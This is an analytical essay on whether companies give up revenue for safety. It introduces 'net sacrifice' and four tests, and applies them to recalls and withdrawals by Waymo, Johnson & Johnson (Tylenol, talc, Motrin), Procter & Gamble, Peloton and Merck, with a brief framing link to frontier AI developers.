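# Companies that gave up revenue over safety: product recalls, withheld products and frontier AI developers

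## What counts as giving up revenue for safety?

A company that learns its product is dangerous can change it, stop selling it, or keep selling it unchanged. People have long disagreed about how often companies stop before they are forced to. One side points to cigarette makers, which kept selling for decades after their own researchers had linked smoking to cancer; asbestos firms, which kept evidence of lung disease from their workers; and refiners, which sold leaded petrol until governments banned it, one country after another. The other side points to Johnson & Johnson, which recalled Tylenol in 1982 after someone laced the painkiller with cyanide; the technology firms that stopped selling facial recognition to the police in 2020; and the AI developers that held back models in 2026.

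The dispute matters more now because of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have at some point published conditions under which they would hold a model back. Whether they would do so with a great deal of money at stake is largely a question about how companies behave, and past cases offer some evidence.

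Some of the disagreement comes from lumping different acts together. In a recall, the maker takes back units it has already sold or shipped, as Johnson & Johnson did with Tylenol capsules. In a withdrawal, the maker stops selling the product, whether or not it takes back the units already sold. A firm that stops selling facial recognition to police forces but leaves the installed copies running has withdrawn it. A withheld product is ready or nearly ready for sale, but its maker decides not to sell it, like a finished AI model that stays inside the company that trained it. In a restricted release, the maker supplies the product only to chosen customers or only with some of its abilities blocked. For example, it might sell a model only to vetted security firms, or sell it to everyone with its hacking abilities blocked.

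American regulators use "recall" broadly. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which covers household goods, applies the word to a range of corrective actions. A car recall usually means a repair, and some now consist of a wireless software update.

### What "voluntary" means in an American recall

Companies like to call their recalls voluntary. In the United States the term is nearly always correct, but it is little guide to how much choice the company had. Three agencies with different powers handle most consumer recalls.

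The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order recalls of some products but can only request recalls of others. *The FDA’s Authority to Recall Products* (Congressional Research Service, 2010) listed four kinds of product whose recall the agency could order: infant formula, medical devices, human tissue and tobacco. The agency could only request recalls of food, drugs and cosmetics. A 2011 law added food, including dietary supplements, to the list, and a later law added cosmetics. Before the 2011 law, the agency had to rely on companies to recall food, according to Food Poisoning Bulletin's *FDA Publishes Draft Guidance on Mandatory Recall Authority*. To order a recall of food or cosmetics, the FDA must find a reasonable probability that the product is adulterated or misbranded and that it will cause serious harm to health or death. The FDA can still only request recalls of most medicines,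 as was the case with Tylenol.

Even when the FDA can order a recall, it first gives the company a chance to act voluntarily, according to Food Safety Magazine's description of the agency's food guidance. The FDA's recall manual includes a notice for this purpose, which tells the company it has the opportunity to start a voluntary recall. If the company recalls its product after receiving the notice, the recall still counts as voluntary.

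The CPSC can order recalls, but the process is slow. It generally has to hold an administrative hearing first, and the company can then challenge the order in federal court, so the commission usually tries to negotiate terms instead, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). *Consumer Product Safety Commission*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, likewise found that the commission relies on voluntary corrective actions more often than on mandatory ones. When a firm refuses to negotiate, the commission publishes its own warning. *Safe at Home* (2024), a report by the advocacy group Public Interest Network, found that the number of these warnings tripled in a single year.

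The meaning of "voluntary" is even less clear for vehicle recalls, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees. NHTSA can order a recall after an investigation, but a manufacturer that concludes a safety defect exists must file a recall report and notify owners even if no official has asked. So "voluntary" can only mean that the company reached that conclusion without an order. Recall Masters, a firm that sells recall services to the car industry, describes all NHTSA recalls as "mandated" and uses "voluntary" for a separate kind of manufacturer's notice.

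Regulators and companies both have reasons to prefer voluntary recalls. An official quoted by the FDA in 2006 said they get defective goods off the market faster than going to court. The company avoids a public dispute and, with vehicles, a possible fine.

NHTSA publishes data that come closer to measuring pressure. It classes recalls as "influenced" if they followed, roughly, a push from the agency, such as a defect investigation, and as "uninfluenced" otherwise. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) lists 123 influenced recalls out of 997 in 2025, about 12%. Those 123 covered 15.8 million of the 31.3 million affected vehicles and items of equipment, or half, so the average influenced recall was about seven times as large as the average uninfluenced one. From 2005 to 2025, influenced recalls made up 14% of the total and 44% of the affected units. Firms may act alone when a recall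 is small and wait for a push when it is big, or NHTSA may spend its limited staff time on defects that affect many vehicles. The totals fit either explanation, and both are probably partly true.

### Waymo's freeway pause

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, stopped freeway driving twice in 2026, and the two stops make a useful pair.

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered freeway construction zones in spring 2026, according to the company's filing with the regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs, and an internal safety committee imposed initial restrictions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. The committee restricted freeway driving the next day. A more senior board decided on a recall on 8 June, and freeway driving resumed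 on 25 June as new software reached the fleet.

Waymo said it had "decided to file a voluntary software recall", in a statement carried by Quartz (2026). In its letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA wrote that Waymo would conduct it "pursuant to Federal law". Both descriptions are accurate. Nobody returned a vehicle, since Waymo owns all 3,871 of them.

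The repair did not prevent further closed-lane incidents. Waymo's cars had eight more between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reported from the recall documents in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The last three came after Waymo changed its software again, on 6 November, to keep its cars away from closed lanes. That same day, one of its cars tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and the video spread widely. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

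Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them, also on 11 November, according to its spokesperson in ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The state's order required the pause in California but did not apply elsewhere, as Potter pointed out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo also gave up freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where it could lawfully have continued them. On 19 November it filed two recalls covering its 4,488 vehicles, again describing them as voluntary, in a statement that Wilkins reproduced in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). At the end of the month it still had no final fix for the closed lanes.

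How free was the part outside California? Legally, quite free. In practice Waymo would have been running the same software past road crews in Arizona just after a state regulator had called it an imminent hazard, and a single injured worker would have put that phrase in front of a jury. The ban probably explains most of the pause; it is hard to read the shared date any other way. Against that, Waymo had stopped in May, apparently without a ban, so it might have stopped again by itself. (Even May is not quite clean. California's spokesperson mentioned "prior restrictions" after the 18 May incidents, and did not make clear who had imposed them.)

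### Net sacrifice

Whether a company gave up revenue for safety depends on how free it was to choose and how much the decision cost. The usual way of reporting that cost is to add what the company spent to the value of what it stopped selling, but this total can be badly wrong.

The better measure is net sacrifice, which is the profit a firm would have made by continuing to sell minus the profit it made by holding back. Someone always has to estimate the first figure because those sales never happened.

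A hypothetical company makes a $100 million annual profit from electric heaters. Newspapers report that the heaters catch fire, and orders fall by 95%. The company then announces a recall, sells nothing for a year and spends $30 million collecting heaters and refunding buyers. The press puts the cost at $130 million, the lost year's profit plus the recall bill.

If the company had kept selling, the few remaining orders would have brought in $5 million. Shops would still have returned their unsold stock, and burned customers would have sued, costing the company a total of $33 million and leaving it with a net loss of $28 million. It lost $30 million by recalling the product, so its net sacrifice was $2 million, although the recall appeared to sacrifice $130 million.

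If the company had made the same recall before the newspapers had the story, its net sacrifice would depend on the chance, p, that the fires would be exposed. If they would have stayed secret for the whole year, selling on would have earned the full $100 million, and the net sacrifice really is $130 million. For other values of p, suppose for simplicity that exposure would come at the start of the year. Selling on is then worth 100 − 128p million dollars on average, and the net sacrifice is 130 − 128p million dollars, or $66 million at even odds. The heaters and refunds are the same in each case, so the difference comes entirely from how much the company could expect to lose by keeping quiet.

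Two corrections lower the real figures further. First, owners never bring back many recalled products, so a recall costs less than the number of units suggests. NHTSA's average completion rate for vehicle recalls ranged from 61.5% to 73.4% for the recall years 2014 to 2024. Second, a recall may keep customers the firm would otherwise have lost for good. If later years are included, the net sacrifice can be negative, meaning the firm made money by being careful.

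### The four tests

Four questions help to sort the cases. Was the restraint voluntary, meaning that the firm could have kept selling without breaking the law or defying a regulator about to act? Was it costly, measured by net sacrifice? Did it begin before there was public proof of harm, and did it last?

Each test is a matter of degree, and the tests are related. The heater example shows why acting early tends to cost more. Early acts also tend to be voluntary, because regulators rarely press a company over a hazard they have not heard of. Only the last test distinguishes giving up a sale from postponing it. Delaying $100 million of profit by six months, at an interest rate of 10% a year, costs a little under $5 million, provided that no rival takes the customers in the meantime.

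Waymo's May pause scores fairly well on freedom and lasted 37 days. Its November pause scores worse on freedom, and it is not yet known how long it will last. Both are hard to score on earliness. The construction zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, but the cars had already shown the fault many times on public roads before each pause. The cost was probably modest, because the cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

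The tests are meant to help predict how a company will behave, and they would be too strict for judging whether a recall protected the public. Recalling a dangerous car under threat of a ban makes people on the road just as safe as recalling it on principle, and a company does nothing wrong if it recalls a product promptly and profits from the good reputation it earns. But a recall made under threat is weak evidence of what the company would do when nobody can threaten it, and a profitable recall is weak evidence of what it would do when safety would reduce its profits.

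### Why the famous cases mislead

Lists of admirable recalls leave out how many companies faced a similar choice, so readers can't judge from them how encouraging the examples are. Ten companies that pass all four tests would be half of the total if twenty had faced such a choice, but only one in a thousand if ten thousand had.

These lists also favor memorable cases, in which the danger was vivid, the company was well known and things ended well, ideally with the brand recovering. A firm that pulled a product early and went bankrupt is less likely to be taught in business schools. A firm that shelved something dangerous before announcing it may have left no public trace, although that could be the purest form of restraint. The lists therefore make restraint look more successful than it is, but they also leave some of it out.

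Calculating a proper base rate would require identifying every case in which a company knew of a serious hazard and could have kept selling, then measuring how often companies stopped, how soon, and how much they gave up on net. NHTSA's tables do not provide this data. The 874 uninfluenced recalls of 2025 are cases where a manufacturer acted, and nobody has a matching count of defects that manufacturers noticed but did not act on. Even knowledge of a hazard is a difficult criterion, because a company can avoid learning of one by not testing for it.

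The best evidence of what firms knew comes from internal papers that lawyers obtain through lawsuits. This evidence covers only firms that were sued, so historians can say much about tobacco and asbestos but little about companies that had similar memos and quietly stopped selling the product.

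## What did the 1982 Tylenol recall cost, and was it a free choice?

Business schools teach the 1982 Tylenol recall as a model of putting safety before profit. Johnson & Johnson sued its insurers to make them pay for the recall, so its lawyers had to explain in court why the company had acted and what would have happened otherwise. The court record, and interviews that executives gave within weeks, support much of the business school account. They also suggest that Johnson & Johnson had few sales left to lose by the time it acted.

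Tylenol is an American brand of acetaminophen, the painkiller known in Britain as paracetamol. In 1982 its maker was McNeil Consumer Products, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. Tylenol held about 35% of a $1 billion market for painkillers. Many customers bought the Extra-Strength version in capsules, which anyone could pull apart and refill. The bottles had no safety seal.

### From two lots to every capsule

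On Wednesday 29 September 1982 a twelve-year-old girl in the Chicago area, Mary Kellerman, died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol. Elsewhere in the area, Adam Janus collapsed at home and died soon afterwards. His brother and sister-in-law then took capsules from a bottle in his kitchen and died too, according to *It Will Take More Than a Band-Aid*, a teaching case from Auburn University's Center for Ethical Organizational Cultures. By Friday seven people were dead. Investigators came to believe that the killer, whom police never caught, had taken bottles from shops, filled capsules with cyanide and put the bottles back.

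Johnson & Johnson learned of the deaths on Thursday morning from a newspaper reporter who called for comment, as Moore recounted in *The fight to save Tylenol* (1982). Its chairman, James Burke, sent McNeil's chairman, David Collins, to the factory in Fort Washington, Pennsylvania. Managers there told Collins they had no cyanide on the premises. Later that day Collins found out that a laboratory next to the plant used cyanide to test raw materials, and the company gave the press a correction the next morning.

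By Thursday night Collins doubted that the poison had come from the plant. Cyanide put into a mixing machine would have spread thinly through capsules sold nationwide, but the deaths were all around Chicago. Before dawn on Friday the company learned that the sixth victim's capsules came from its other factory, in Texas, which nearly ruled out an accident or sabotage in production. Collins remembered thinking mainly that the company now had to recall two lots instead of one.

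At first the company recalled only those two lots. On the Friday it also joined the FDA in telling the public not to take any Tylenol, according to O'Dwyer's *NYT Foster Obit Repeats Tylenol PR Myths* (2013), a sceptical account in a public relations trade publication. Chicago's mayor, Jane Byrne, had all Tylenol products removed from the city's shops within 48 hours, according to the Chicago History Museum. By Sunday, television advertisements for Extra-Strength Tylenol had stopped, and tests on thousands of capsules from five states between California and Texas had found no cyanide, according to that day's radio news as reported in Past Daily's *October 3, 1982*.

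On Monday Burke went to Washington to meet the FBI and the FDA. He had begun to argue for recalling every Extra-Strength capsule in the country, and both agencies advised him not to do it hastily. The FBI thought a national recall would show the poisoner that one person could cripple a large corporation. The FDA thought it might cause more anxiety than it relieved. Then a man in California fell ill after taking Tylenol capsules containing strychnine, apparently the work of a copycat. On Tuesday 5 October the FDA agreed that Burke had to recall all Tylenol capsules, some 31 million bottles with a retail value of over $100 million. The company also stopped making the capsules.

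Time's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983) described Burke as going against the advice of government agents. That was true on Monday but only partly true on Tuesday, because the FDA had come to agree with him by then. Moore's account of the advice also relies on what Burke said about it. The company did not treat the FDA as an opponent afterwards. Johnson & Johnson's *Letter to the Honorable Richard S. Schweiker* (1982), sent to the health secretary, praised his department for enabling everyone to move quickly.

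### The bill

Johnson & Johnson put the cost of the recall at $100 million before tax, mostly for buying bottles back from shops and customers and shipping them to disposal sites. The charge after tax was $50 million. Third-quarter earnings fell to 51 cents a share, from 78 cents a year earlier.

Other sources give different figures. EBSCO's *Seven People Die After Taking Cyanide-Laced Tylenol* gives $240 million, without saying what it includes. In the insurance case, *McNeilab, Inc. v. North River Ins. Co.*, estimates ranged from $40 million to $150 million, and the federal judge accepted about $100 million (Barry, 1986). Behof (1982), reporting for the Chicago Sun-Times, wrote that the $50 million charge covered the recall and destruction of 22 million bottles, 9 million fewer than the usual total. Some of the difference may be bottles that frightened customers had already thrown away,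 which the company promised to replace without proof of purchase.

The brand was worth far more than the recalled stock. Tylenol brought in an estimated 7% of Johnson & Johnson's worldwide sales in 1981 and 15 to 20% of its profits. McNeil's executives had expected it to take more than half the painkiller market by 1986. After the poisonings, sales of Tylenol products at first fell by 80%, and the brand's market share dropped from 35% to 7%.

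The recall can't have caused most of the 80% fall in Tylenol sales. Capsules made up only 35 to 40% of the line, so removing them alone would have cut sales by about that much. The rest of the line, mainly the tablets that Johnson & Johnson was urging people to buy instead, must also have lost at least two-thirds of its sales.

In Burke's surveys, 87% of Tylenol users said they realised that the maker was not responsible for the deaths. But 61% said they were unlikely to buy Extra-Strength capsules in future, and half said the same about the tablets.

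The brand recovered faster than most people in advertising expected. Capsules began returning to shops after about ten weeks, in packaging with glued box flaps, a plastic seal round the neck of the bottle and a foil seal under the cap. The company distributed 80 million coupons worth $2.50 each and sent more than 2,000 salespeople to visit doctors and pharmacists. By October 1983 Tylenol had nearly 29% of the market, over 80% of its old share, and Barry wrote in 1986 that it had since passed its former level. The company's share price recovered sooner. It was $46.13 the night before the poisonings, fell about seven dollars within days, and closed at $47.13 on 11 November, although the stock market as a whole was rising that autumn.

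Johnson & Johnson's profits grew by 16.9% a year from 1976 to 1982, but rose only 4.5% in 1983 and fell 6% in 1984, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Tylenol fatality case finds Johnson & Johnson better able to regain stride*. The Tylenol crisis may explain some of this, but the firm had other weak businesses at the time.

### What the alternative looked like

The recall's net cost depends on what would have happened if the company had kept selling Tylenol, and by 5 October that was not an attractive option. O'Dwyer's reports that almost every store in the country had already taken Tylenol off its shelves. "Almost every" may be too strong, since the account gives no count and aims to debunk the legend, but stores had good reason to remove Tylenol once its own maker had told people not to take it. Chicago's ban on all Tylenol products was still in force in mid-November.

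The law also limited Johnson & Johnson's choice, even though the FDA had no power to order a recall. In the insurance case, the company admitted that it would have been negligent, or grossly negligent, if it had left Tylenol on the market and someone else had died. The admission suited its argument that the recall had saved the insurers from claims they would have had to pay. Judge Barry went further, writing that ignoring the poisonings would "most certainly" have been wilful conduct and that further deaths might well have led to criminal liability. During the recall, three more potentially lethal doses turned up in bottles from the Chicago area.

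Burke could choose how wide to make the recall. On Monday, every known poisoned bottle was from the Chicago area, and the capsules tested elsewhere contained no cyanide. Johnson & Johnson could have limited the recall to Chicago with the government's approval, but Burke was already arguing for a national one. Barry remarked that the company had had time to consider several options and had apparently chosen the most expensive.

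Johnson & Johnson had no recall insurance in 1982. It had let an earlier policy lapse, and in 1979 its risk manager advised that new cover would be prohibitively expensive. Its lawyers did not look for another policy that might pay until after the recall. They then argued that ordinary liability insurance covered it, but Judge Barry rejected the claim on every ground. An appeals court affirmed the ruling in *Appeal of McNeilab, Inc.* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, 1987). Shareholders therefore bore the full cost, less the tax relief.

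### An estimate of the net sacrifice

Suppose Johnson & Johnson had recalled capsules only around Chicago and left the rest on sale for the roughly three months it took to get the new packaging into most shops. A rough after-tax estimate requires three more assumptions.

The estimate rests on three assumptions. The first is that Tylenol made a profit of 25 cents on each dollar of sales. Johnson & Johnson as a whole made about 11 cents in early 1985 and early 1986, judging by figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Scare Cited as J&J Reports Loss*, and a brand with 7% of the sales and 15 to 20% of the profits earns at least twice the company's average. The second is that demand for capsules outside Chicago was 80% below normal, like demand for the brand as a whole. The third is that shops would have returned half of the recalled stock for a refund even without the recall.

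Tylenol's over-the-counter products normally brought in about $100 million a quarter, including $35 million to $40 million from capsules. After an 80% fall, quarterly capsule sales would have been $7 million to $8 million, with a profit of about $2 million. Johnson & Johnson gave up only these remaining sales. If shops would have returned half the stock anyway, the company could have avoided only half of the $50 million recall charge. Adding that $25 million to the lost profit gives an immediate net sacrifice of about $27 million. The total is $52 million if shops would have returned nothing, and $7 million if they would have returned 90% of the stock.

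The assumption about shops is a guess, and it affects the answer more than anything else. None of the three figures includes the recall's effect on future sales, which were worth much more. The company had expected to sell $500 million of Tylenol in 1983, for a profit of $125 million at 25 cents on the dollar. Some analysts now thought it would be lucky to sell half that amount. If the recall alone saved a tenth of expected sales, it earned back $12.5 million a year and covered its cost in a little over two years.

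Burke could not know that on 5 October, when the consensus in the advertising industry was that the Tylenol name was finished. Even so, the recall was a good bet. A brand that earns $125 million a year is worth perhaps $1.25 billion, so a $27 million recall would break even if it raised the brand's chance of survival by just over two percentage points. It is hard to believe that it did less. Nobody can separate the recall's effect from that of the coupons, the seals and the advertising, but once later years are included, Johnson & Johnson most likely gained more from the recall than it spent.

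The recall also came after seven deaths and lasted about ten weeks, so it does badly on earliness and duration as well as cost, three of the four tests.

### Credo, culprit, seals and size

The usual explanation for the recall is the company's credo, a statement of its duties that Robert Wood Johnson, then chairman, wrote in 1943. It puts the doctors, nurses, patients and parents who use the products first, then employees and communities, and stockholders last. The Auburn case treats the credo as crucial in 1982. Moore's long account from that November explains the decision without mentioning it, but that is weak evidence that the credo had no influence, since people don't always name the principles they follow.

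Burke testified that the company had both moral and business reasons for the recall. In court the company's lawyer called preventing further deaths the principal factor, and the company maintained that the moral reason would have been enough. That may well be true, but the moral course and the profitable one were nearly the same in 1982, so the recall can't show which the company would have chosen if they had conflicted. Burke seems to have felt no conflict, and described restoring the brand as "a moral imperative as well as good business".

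Other circumstances would have made the recall easier for any company, with or without a credo. An outsider had poisoned the capsules, so Johnson & Johnson could recall every one without admitting a mistake, and four years later it was still contesting liability for the seven deaths. A company that recalls a badly designed heater, by contrast, gives the people it burned evidence to use against the company.

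The company could also fix the safety problem without giving up Tylenol. Burke estimated that the new packaging would cost 2.4 cents a package, and the company could offer tablets with the same drug until the packaging was ready. One executive told Moore that the brand would still lead the market even if it won back only half of its former sales.

The size of Johnson & Johnson, which owned 149 companies besides McNeil, also made the recall easier. Burke said, "If Tylenol had been a separate company, the decisions would have been much tougher." He was defending big business at the time and had a motive to say so, but the figures support him. On the margin assumed above, the after-tax cost of the recall was more than half of what Tylenol earned in a year, but only about a tenth of the whole group's annual profit. A separate Tylenol company would have had to find the same money just as it lost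 four-fifths of its sales, and its bankers might have objected to buying back bottles that the FBI wanted left alone.

Johnson & Johnson's size gave it a reason to pay for the recall as well as the money to do so. Before the poisonings, fewer than 1% of consumers knew that it owned Tylenol. Within weeks more than 47% did, and Burke worried about the company's name, which was also on its baby products and Band-Aids.

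But a rich parent company helps only if it makes the decision itself, because managers who answer for one product's profits tend to think like the owners of a one-product company. Johnson & Johnson normally let its subsidiaries run themselves and would have expected McNeil to handle an ordinary crisis alone. Burke took charge of this one, and later said it had been hard to convince McNeil's people that headquarters did not care what the solution cost.

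### The same company, other hazards

If the credo explains the 1982 recall, it should also have shaped how Johnson & Johnson treated other hazards. The company next faced a very similar case in February 1986, when Diane Elsroth died in New York state after taking Tylenol capsules that contained cyanide, despite the triple seals on the packaging. Investigators found a second poisoned bottle, from a different factory, in the suburb of Bronxville, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Agencies Pursue Massive Probe of Tylenol Poisoning*.

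This time Burke stopped production of all the company's non-prescription capsules. The decision cost $85 million after tax, including the recall and free replacements, compared with $50 million in 1982. Capsules accounted for about a third of Tylenol's $525 million of annual sales, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*. No regulator required the company to give up capsules. When a rival, Bristol-Myers, also abandoned them after someone tampered with its Excedrin, the FDA still leaned towards letting manufacturers decide the future of capsules, according to Pink Sheet's *BristolMyers Discontinuing OTC Capsule Business With Plans to Introduce New Caplet Dosages*.

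The company's decision to stop selling capsules is therefore a better example of restraint than the famous recall, because no one ordered it, it cost more, and it was meant to be permanent. But the company had a substitute ready in the caplet, a solid pill shaped like a capsule. Pink Sheet's *McNeil Tylenol Caplet and Tablet Production Is Running Triple Time* describes how McNeil ran extra shifts at its plants to fill the empty shelves before competitors could.

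Burke said that after the Chicago deaths the company chose to triple-seal the bottles, wait for a way to seal the capsules themselves and encourage a gradual move to caplets (The Press, *Pain-killer sales stopped*, 1986). Capsules were a good business. In 1982 an Extra-Strength capsule sold for about five and a half cents, a penny more than a tablet of the same drug, and a Merrill Lynch analyst credited capsules with much of the growth in what Americans spent per headache. Customers liked capsules, and sealing the bottles was reasonable given what the company knew, but the cheaper repair failed, and it had kept the vulnerable product on sale.

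By 2009 Burke had retired, and the company itself had caused the hazards. That year McNeil hired private firms to buy defective Motrin, another of its painkillers, from shops, and did not tell the FDA. The purchases became public when a congressional committee investigated a series of McNeil recalls. A spokeswoman said that the purchases were not a recall and did not have to be reported, because the defect posed no safety risk.

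If the spokeswoman was right about the risk, the Motrin episode is evidence of the company's lack of openness more than of a willingness to endanger customers. McNeil was prepared to pay to get the tablets back, as in 1982, but wanted to do it without anyone noticing. Its slowness over Tylenol is harder to excuse. McNeil had been receiving complaints about mouldy-smelling bottles, some from people with nausea and vomiting, for 20 months before it recalled several hundred batches of medicine, according to the FDA warning letter described in Maclean's *Johnson & Johnson's recall response criticized*. In 2011 the company accepted a consent decree that set a strict timetable for repairs at its factories, including the one at Fort Washington that Collins had flown to in 1982.

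Some critics blamed the group's decentralisation and cost-cutting. The chief executive, William Weldon, replied that if decentralisation were the cause, every division would have had trouble, not only McNeil. That doesn't quite answer the criticism, because decentralisation can be harmless for years in divisions that happen to be well run.

The most serious contrast with the Tylenol recall is Johnson & Johnson's handling of its talc baby powder. Natural deposits of talc can contain asbestos, which causes cancer. Concern about talc itself dates from 1971, when scientists found particles of it in ovarian and cervical tumours. In 1973 a press report suggested that some baby powder contained asbestos. Moore, writing in 1982, called the report misleading and said that the company still resented it. Company papers that emerged in later lawsuits record small amounts of asbestos in some tests of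 its talc from the 1970s on, and the company did not give the FDA all of those results. Johnson & Johnson denies that its powder contained asbestos or caused cancer. It sold the talc version in the United States and Canada until 2020, by which time demand had fallen and thousands of people had sued.

Johnson & Johnson was far richer than in 1982, baby powder was a small part of its business, and it already sold a cornstarch version, but these advantages were not enough to prompt an early withdrawal. Withdrawing the powder in the 1970s would have cast doubt on the company's own product and on the name it most wanted to protect. Few customers had heard of the hazard, and the company's scientists could dispute it, whereas nobody could dispute the cyanide in the Tylenol.

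Cassels (2026), reviewing *No More Tears*, the journalist Gardiner Harris's book on Johnson & Johnson, writes of the company's "myth of corporate virtue" and cites Harris's finding that it used illegal tactics to market six of its seven best-selling drugs in 2003. "Myth" is too strong for Tylenol, because Burke pressed for the wider recall before the FDA agreed to it. The credo may have helped because Burke, the chairman, believed in it, but it was also company policy throughout the years of talc and Motrin.

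## How have other firms acted when the product itself was the danger?

A stranger had put the cyanide in Tylenol, but companies usually face a harder choice because the product itself is dangerous. Procter & Gamble, Peloton, Merck, DuPont and the CVS pharmacy chain all sold such products and eventually stopped. Procter & Gamble stopped about a month after the first strong evidence against its product, and the others took years.

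### Rely tampons and the Tread+ treadmill

Procter & Gamble, the American household goods company, sold a very absorbent tampon called Rely. It was on sale nationally by the end of 1979 and had 20% of the market by August 1980, according to Time's *Tampon Tussle*. Doctors were then just learning about toxic shock syndrome, a sudden illness caused by a bacterial toxin, with high fever, a rash and a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Of 772 women with the menstrual form in 1980, 38 died, according to *Reduced Incidence of Menstrual Toxic-Shock Syndrome*, a review by the CDC, the federal public health agency.

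The CDC linked toxic shock syndrome to tampons in June 1980 but saw no difference between brands. Procter & Gamble ran its own studies of its Rely tampons and found no significant link. According to the Eighth Circuit's decision in *Kehm v. the Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (1983), the company received a credible report on 8 August that a Rely user had died of the syndrome. On 21 August it learned of a Minnesota study in which the share of Rely users was twice as high among patients as among other women who used tampons. Patricia Kehm, whose family brought the lawsuit, started using Rely on 2 September and died on 6 September. The CDC published a study confirming the Minnesota pattern on 19 September, and the company withdrew Rely three days later.

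A major dispute at her trial was how freely the company had withdrawn Rely. The company's lawyers called the withdrawal voluntary at least four times. The family's lawyers presented evidence that the FDA had recommended removing Rely and that the company had asked the CDC not to name the brand in its study. Another court, quoted in Kohen's *The History of the Regulation of Menstrual Tampons* (2001), found that the company acted before the FDA threatened any legal action. Both accounts can be true, since the FDA could have recommended removal without threatening the company. The company also had a legal reason to move first. The agreement it signed with the FDA on 26 September did not require it to call Rely unsafe, and the teaching case *Procter and Gamble and Toxic Shock Syndrome* attributes the agreement partly to fear of a forced recall, which would have required the company to say so.

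The withdrawal cost an estimated $75 million after tax, compared with a profit of $640 million the year before. The net sacrifice was surely smaller, because shops were already dropping the brand. Time reported that tampons made up less than 1% of the company's sales. Rely therefore does moderately well on freedom and poorly on cost. The withdrawal was permanent, and it came after deaths but before anyone understood how the tampon caused the illness. The appeals court held that the company had not been reckless, given how uncertain the science was that summer.

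Peloton, which sells exercise machines with online classes, resisted its regulator for longer. Its Tread+ treadmill, priced at about $4,295, could pull children, pets and objects under the back of the belt. Peloton began receiving reports of this in December 2018 and had more than 150 by the time it reported the problem to the CPSC. In 2023 it agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million for the delay.

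In March 2021 Peloton disclosed that a child had died in an accident involving one of its treadmills. On 17 April the CPSC (2021) warned the public about the machine. Peloton's chief executive, John Foley, called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said he did not intend to recall the treadmill, according to Fortune (2021). Peloton recalled it on 5 May, and its shares closed 15% lower. The recall covered about 125,000 machines and offered full refunds, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Peloton Recalls Tread and Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Dies* (2021).

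Foley apologised for his first response. The CPSC's acting chairman said the agreement had taken "weeks of intense negotiation", so Peloton was probably discussing terms soon after Foley's public refusal, if not before. Consumer Reports (2021) called the recall the right move and blamed the delay partly on weak product safety law. Peloton expected to lose $165 million of revenue that quarter. It began selling a redesigned Tread+ in late 2023. The recall was costly, but it was late and not freely chosen, and it shows little about what Peloton would have done without the CPSC.

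### Vioxx

Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx in 2004 was much larger, and people still disagree about whether it was prompt. Merck began selling Vioxx (rofecoxib), an arthritis painkiller, in 1999. It designed the drug to avoid the stomach bleeding that older painkillers such as naproxen can cause. Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, about 11% of Merck's sales, and was the company's second-biggest drug, according to Pharmafile's *Markets stunned as Merck withdraws blockbuster Vioxx* (2004).

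The first serious warning came from a trial called VIGOR, which Merck ran to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx, at twice the usual long-term dose, or naproxen, for nine months on average. Merck received the results in March 2000. Fewer patients on Vioxx had severe stomach or gut complications such as major bleeding (16, compared with 37 on naproxen), but more had heart attacks (20, compared with 4).

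No one in VIGOR took a placebo, so the trial could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck's researchers argued that naproxen had protected the heart, as NEJM Clinician recounts. This was reasonable, because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But if Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented 16 of 20 heart attacks, or 80%, whereas aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. Merck's explanation therefore also required chance to have exaggerated naproxen's effect. With so few heart attacks, the published margin of error ran from a 30% reduction to a 90% one, so an effect like aspirin's was just about possible.

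The second trial, APPROVe, settled most of the argument. Merck was testing whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps from recurring, and this time the comparison group took a placebo. Of about 2,600 patients, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a clot, compared with 26 on placebo. The yearly rate on Vioxx was 1.50 events per 100 patients, nearly double the 0.78 on placebo. At those rates, a million people taking Vioxx for a year would have about 7,000 extra events. Merck reported that the excess appeared only after 18 months of treatment, but a 2006 correction weakened the statistical evidence for that threshold.

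Merck stopped the trial two months early and withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, about a week after learning the results. Merck told doctors that the decision took effect immediately.

Merck's defenders have a good case about that week. The FDA had not asked for a withdrawal, and Raymond Gilmartin, Merck's chief executive, said the company believed it could have kept selling Vioxx with a new label, according to California Healthline's *Merck Withdraws Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. A panel of FDA advisers supported that view in February 2005, when it voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could be sold again. Pfizer kept its similar drug, Celebrex, on the market. Merck's shares fell 27% in a day, cutting its market value by about $26 billion, according to PBS (2004). Merck had also found the danger in its own trial, APPROVe, which started enrolling patients in 2000 and used outside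 experts to judge which events counted as heart attacks and strokes. On this reading, Merck waited for a fair test and then acted on the result at once.

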